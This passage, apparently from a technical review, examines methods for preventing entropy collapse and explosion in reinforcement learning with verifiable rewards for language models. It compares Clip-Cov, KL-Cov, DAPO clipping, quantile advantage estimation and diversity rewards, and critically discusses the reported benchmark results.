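Apart from constants, label smoothing penalises the KL divergence D(u‖p) and the confidence penalty penalises D(p‖u), where u is the uniform distribution and p is the model's distribution. The order matters when a model is nearly certain. Suppose one of four options has almost all the probability, and each of the other three drops from 0.01 to 0.0001. D(u‖p) rises from 2.1 to 5.5 nats and would keep rising if those probabilities fell further, while D(p‖u) rises only from 1.22 to 1.38 nats and can never exceed 1.39. The confidence penalty, like the entropy bonus, can therefore do little to reverse a collapse that is almost complete.

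Both methods ignore what the options mean. If a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens exactly fitted targets smoothed with an ε of 0.1, its entropy would be 1.41 nats even where only one token was correct. Sampled at a temperature of 1, it would pick a random token at about one position in ten. Its entropy would be high, but the extra variety would consist of errors.

Both methods remain reasonable choices for keeping classifiers calibrated, but the evidence doesn't necessarily apply to language models trained with RLVR. The comparisons by Jin and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Hao and colleagues include neither method.

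### Changing which tokens affect the update

A more selective approach changes only the updates that lower entropy most. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper clipping bound from 1.20 to 1.28 so that rare rewarded tokens can gain probability faster. A token that starts at probability 0.01 and is rewarded in every batch needs about 22 batches to reach 0.5 under the old bound and about 16 under the new one. According to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), DAPO also removes the KL penalty and uses only questions that drew both right and wrong answers.

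Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues introduced, select tokens by their contribution to the covariance between log-probability and advantage. For token i, this contribution is

(ln πᵢ − average ln π) × (Aᵢ − average A)

In the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the average contribution per token was 0.003, but the top 2% of tokens averaged 1.385. Clip-Cov removes one token in 5,000 from the update, chosen at random from those with contributions between 1 and 5. KL-Cov selects the tokens with the highest contributions, one in 500 for the 7-billion-parameter model and one in 5,000 for the 32-billion-parameter model, and penalises the KL divergence at those tokens between the new model and the one that wrote the answers.

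Tokens that are already likely can hardly reach the highest contributions, even though Cui and colleagues describe entropy loss mainly as the result of rewarding them. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so a token's log-probability can exceed the average by at most the average surprise. With eight answers per question, the largest possible advantage is about 2.65. If the average surprise is 0.3 nats, a rewarded token's contribution is at most about 0.8 (0.3 × 2.65), which is below Clip-Cov's range. A penalised token with a probability of 0.005 and an advantage of −1 has a contribution of 5. At that level of entropy, Clip-Cov therefore mostly protects rare tokens in wrong answers, much as the lower clipping bound does.

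Jin and colleagues propose Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. In one version, the weight rises by 0.05 when entropy is above 0.2 nats and falls by 0.05 when it is below. Two other versions raise the weight on a fixed schedule. In both, entropy rose at first and then declined as the weight increased.

Methods that give larger advantages to high-entropy tokens are meant to keep entropy up, but they can make it fall faster. Hao and colleagues show that updates change entropy more at these tokens, in either direction, so larger advantages speed up whatever change is already happening. Once entropy had started to fall, it collapsed faster under two such methods than under GRPO. One of them, GTPO, also drove entropy close to zero in the comparison by Yu, Li and Wu.

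Two newer methods estimate how much each token's update will change entropy. Hao and colleagues' STEER gives less weight to tokens with large estimated changes, down to a minimum of 0.7. Xu and colleagues' OPEFO compares the total estimated increase in a batch, U, with the total decrease, D, and calculates

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

The method multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ. For example, if the updates that lower entropy total D = 3 and those that raise it total U = 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5.

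### How much accuracy improves

Cui and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5-32B are the best-known evidence for these methods. On AIME 2024, the model scored 21.8% with GRPO, 35.6% with the higher upper clipping bound, 32.3% with Clip-Cov and 36.8% with KL-Cov.

All three methods clearly beat GRPO on this test, but it has only 30 problems, too few to show which of the three is best. The higher bound lowered the MATH500 score from 84.2% to 77.2%, while Clip-Cov raised it to 87.0%. The benefit was much smaller at 7 billion parameters, where AIME 2024 scores were 21.2% with GRPO, 18.1% with the higher bound, 22.1% with Clip-Cov and 22.6% with KL-Cov. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model benefited more because it had more potential for exploration to uncover.

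The scripts in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of an open-source training library, make these experiments easy to repeat. Three groups have since compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same training problems. The table gives their average scores in percent. Hao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used six mathematics tests, and Jin and colleagues used five.

| Method | Hao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
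|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, several updates per batch | 44.2 | 45.5 | 45.0 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | not reported | 50.1 | 44.1 |
| Fixed entropy bonus | 44.5 | 47.8 | not reported |
| Higher upper bound | 44.7 | 49.8 | 44.0 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.7 | 50.7 | 45.0 |
| KL-Cov | 44.4 | 50.5 | 43.5 |
| The group's own method | 48.6 | 52.4 | 45.7 |

Clip-Cov gained 1.5 points over GRPO in one study, 5.2 in another and nothing in the third. In each study, the researchers' own method scored highest. This is common in machine learning papers and may partly reflect how carefully researchers tune their own methods.

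Xu and colleagues report the largest gains, but their results suggest that higher entropy was not the main reason. GRPO with one update per batch scored 50.1%, close to Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, even though its entropy collapsed to nearly zero. It used a higher learning rate than GRPO with eight updates, which could also have helped. The result was similar on Qwen3-4B-Base, where one-update GRPO scored 50.1%. The paper lists averages of 48.9% for Clip-Cov and 49.2% for KL-Cov on that model, but the individual scores average 50.3% for both.

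OPEFO beat one-update GRPO by about two points on both models, a fairer comparison because the two methods shared the same settings. However, the gain is hard to attribute to balancing entropy. Xu and colleagues write that λ was positive throughout training and averaged about 0.001, so in a typical step the method changed the weights by around 0.1%. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on the same six tests, which inflates every score and can hide a failure late in training.

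In one run, Jin and colleagues ignored a random share of the positive-advantage tokens. This run is a useful control because it did not use covariance. It scored 44.9%, almost the same as Clip-Cov, so choosing tokens by covariance made little difference to accuracy in their set-up. Clip-Cov also does not guarantee stable training, since its larger run failed in Yu, Li and Wu's comparison.

### Entropy explosion

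Entropy explosion is a large, uncontrolled rise in entropy that can stall training, just as collapse can. Wu and colleagues observed it when they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO. DAPO's higher clipping bound prevented collapse, but entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100, entropy stayed high and unstable, and accuracy stopped improving.

The extra entropy did not make the reasoning more varied. At step 20, the high-entropy tokens included hesitant words such as "wait" and "perhaps". By step 80, the model mostly used formulaic words such as "so" and "let" at these positions. Lowering the upper bound did not solve the problem either. AIME 2024 accuracy was 39.7% at the usual bound of 1.28, 40.6% at 1.26, and between 32% and 35% at bounds of 1.20 to 1.24.

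Wu and colleagues found that answers with negative advantages caused most of the rise in entropy. On a hard question most answers are wrong, and penalising them all spreads probability over the alternatives without indicating which is better.

Their remedy, quantile advantage estimation, changes the baseline that GRPO subtracts from each reward. It uses a quantile of the group's rewards, set by a number K between 0 and 1, instead of their mean. When rewards are 0 or 1, the baseline is 0 if the share of correct answers is at most 1 − K, and 1 otherwise. The table compares the advantages for groups of four answers with K = 0.4.

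| Correct answers in the group | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Quantile, correct | Quantile, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | −2.31 |

On hard questions, the model learns only from its rare successes, which removes the penalties that raise entropy. On easy questions, it learns only from its remaining mistakes, which removes the rewards that lower entropy. About 80% of answers had an advantage of zero and did not affect the update.

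Wu and colleagues prove that, of all baselines between 0 and 1, the quantile gives the smallest entropy change on hard questions and the largest on easy ones. They call this two-sided entropy safety. The proof covers one small step and only compares baselines, so it does not guarantee that entropy stays within a particular range over a whole run.

The method raised DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 39.7% to 48.2%. Pass@16 hardly changed, going from 71.2% to 71.6%, so the model became more reliable without solving many more problems. Accuracy rose less on AIME 2025, from 32.7% to 34.9%. When Wu and colleagues added the method to KL-Cov, accuracy stayed about the same on both tests, but pass@16 rose by four to six points.

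An experiment with half of the method supports their explanation. At the higher clipping bound, removing only the penalties on hard questions worked almost as well as the full method. At the usual bound of 1.20, where collapse was the greater danger, removing the rewards on easy questions mattered more. A developer therefore needs to know which way entropy is moving before choosing K. Wu and colleagues recommend a K of 0.6 when entropy is low and 0.4 when it is high.

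### Rewarding and requesting different answers

Entropy bonuses, label smoothing and confidence penalties reward spreading probability over any tokens, including synonyms and mistakes. Clipping and reweighting also act on tokens, but they change how scored answers update the model, so they can help it keep producing different correct answers. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, average pass@64 on the mathematics tests was 71.3% for ordinary GRPO, 73.8% with the higher clipping bound, 74.4% with KL-Cov and 75.8% with Clip-Cov. These gains are evidence of useful variety, although GRPO with one update per batch reached 74.4% without any of these methods.

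To target meaning directly, training can give a larger reward to a correct answer that differs from the other correct answers. One simple version calculates the share d of the other correct answers that use a different method, and sets

reward = correct × (1 + w × d)

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and w sets the strength of the diversity reward. Multiplying by correctness stops the model from earning points for original mistakes.

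The weight w has to be chosen carefully because GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose six of eight answers are correct, and five of the six use the same method. If the reward were correct × d, those five would get 0.2 each, the unusual one would get 1 and the two wrong ones would get 0. The mean would be 0.25, so the five common answers would have negative advantages, and training would discourage a correct method because it was common. With the formula above and a w of 0.2, the five get 1.04 each, the unusual one gets 1.2 and the mean is 0.8, so all the correct answers have positive advantages.

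The program also needs a reliable way to tell methods apart. Grouping mathematics answers by final result would make d zero every time, and grouping by wording would reward paraphrases. A language model could compare the methods, but training might exploit that model's mistakes.

The automated research loops provide some evidence that favouring a variety of methods can help. But they never changed the language model's weights, so a diversity reward during RLVR could have a different effect.

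Verbalized sampling changes the prompt without changing the model's weights. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A request for one metaphor about time usually produces a comparison to a river, but a list of five has to include alternatives. If the model gave five different metaphors probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the final choice would have an entropy of 1.47 nats, equivalent to 4.4 equally likely options.

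Answers can differ in meaning without high token entropy if each is drawn at random from a list the model writes. The model could write exactly the same list every time, with a token entropy of zero, and the final answers would still vary. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, too, most of the rarer metaphors came from models that offered several.

Verbalized sampling has limits as a remedy for collapse. The probabilities a model states may not match its real ones, and an overconfident model could give its first answer a probability of 0.99. Generating a list of five full solutions also takes about five times as much compute as generating one. More fundamentally, verbalized sampling can't restore a method that training has removed, because a prompt can only bring out alternatives the model still has.

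### When training controls the warning sign

Adaptive control makes entropy less useful as an early warning. By counteracting any fall, the controller can hold entropy at 0.2 nats even while the model is losing useful variety, so an alarm for falling entropy would never go off while the controller worked.

The average entropy can also stay the same while the tokens that contribute to it change. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and 20 of them determine the method. If those 20 have an entropy of 1 nat each and the others have 0.184 each, the average is 0.2. If the 20 drop to zero, the controller needs to raise the others only to 0.204 to restore the average. The entropy curve would stay flat even though the model no longer varied its method.

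Runs can end with similar entropy but different accuracy, as Jin and colleagues' results show. Adaptive control with a target of 0.2, KL-Cov and the entropy-guided version of their own method all ended between 0.187 and 0.197 nats, but their average accuracy in mathematics was 43.1%, 43.5% and 45.7%, respectively. He and colleagues compared sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 during training while adaptive control held entropy at around 0.2. The run at 0.6 started with lower entropy and learned more slowly, but the controlled entropy did not show that difference later on.

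When a method holds entropy level, the strength of its control might be a better warning signal than entropy itself. If the bonus coefficient keeps growing while entropy stays level, training must be pushing entropy down harder. In OPEFO, λ plays the same role. Xu and colleagues found that λ fell early in training and rose later, but they did not connect either change with a failure. Control strength would need the same tests of lead time and false alarms as any other warning signal.

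Fixed methods cause a milder version of the problem. With a higher clipping bound or Clip-Cov, entropy can still move, but a threshold from ordinary GRPO runs no longer applies. Adding an entropy bonus in response to an alarm, as *Long-MDR* does, also changes what later readings mean. It is safer to measure something the training method does not control directly, such as the variety of approaches the model uses to solve a fixed set of questions.

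### Performance on other tasks

He and colleagues present preventing collapse as a way to improve performance on unfamiliar data, but they tested their models on mathematics and coding, the same subjects they trained them on. Jin and colleagues ran a harder test, training only on mathematics and also measuring coding and instruction-following. The table gives averages in percent for both groups of tests.

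| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy, mathematics | Pass@64, mathematics | Accuracy, other tasks | Pass@64, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 20.40 | 68.35 | 13.15 | 55.30 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 44.99 | 71.26 | 21.10 | 52.47 |
| Higher upper bound | 0.539 | 43.96 | 73.80 | 18.62 | 49.27 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 44.96 | 75.83 | 19.45 | 51.81 |
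| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.54 | 74.43 | 19.21 | 51.64 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.35 | 73.75 | 17.98 | 51.07 |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting, entropy-guided | 0.187 | 45.66 | 73.19 | 19.39 | 49.95 |

Ordinary GRPO, whose entropy collapsed, had the highest accuracy on the other tasks of all 19 trained models that Jin and colleagues report, including those not in the table. Across these models, final entropy has a rank correlation of −0.70 with accuracy on the other tasks, −0.06 with accuracy on mathematics, the training subject, and +0.72 with pass@64 on mathematics. Models with higher final entropy tended to solve more mathematics problems when given many attempts, but they were less accurate on the other tasks.

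Most of the difference came from coding. GRPO solved 12.4% of coding problems per attempt, compared with 5.9% for the run with the higher bound. That run did slightly better at following instructions (31.4% against 29.8%). Sampling noise may explain part of this, because one unlikely token can break a program but is often harmless in prose. Testing the models at several temperatures would help separate that effect from a real loss of skill. On the other tasks, the untrained model had a higher pass@64 than every trained model.

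These are single runs of one model, and the 19 models are variations on the same recipe, so the correlations may not hold elsewhere. The correlations are still evidence against the assumption that a method that keeps entropy up will make a model less brittle.

STEER has the most encouraging result on data from a different source. Hao and colleagues trained code-editing models on a private dataset and tested them on Zeta, a public one. STEER scored about two points higher than GRPO at all three model sizes, for example 24.0% against 22.0% at 7 billion parameters. However, the task was the same in training and testing, and the comparison included no other entropy method. A test of brittleness would also have to change the problems themselves and compare models trained with and without each method.
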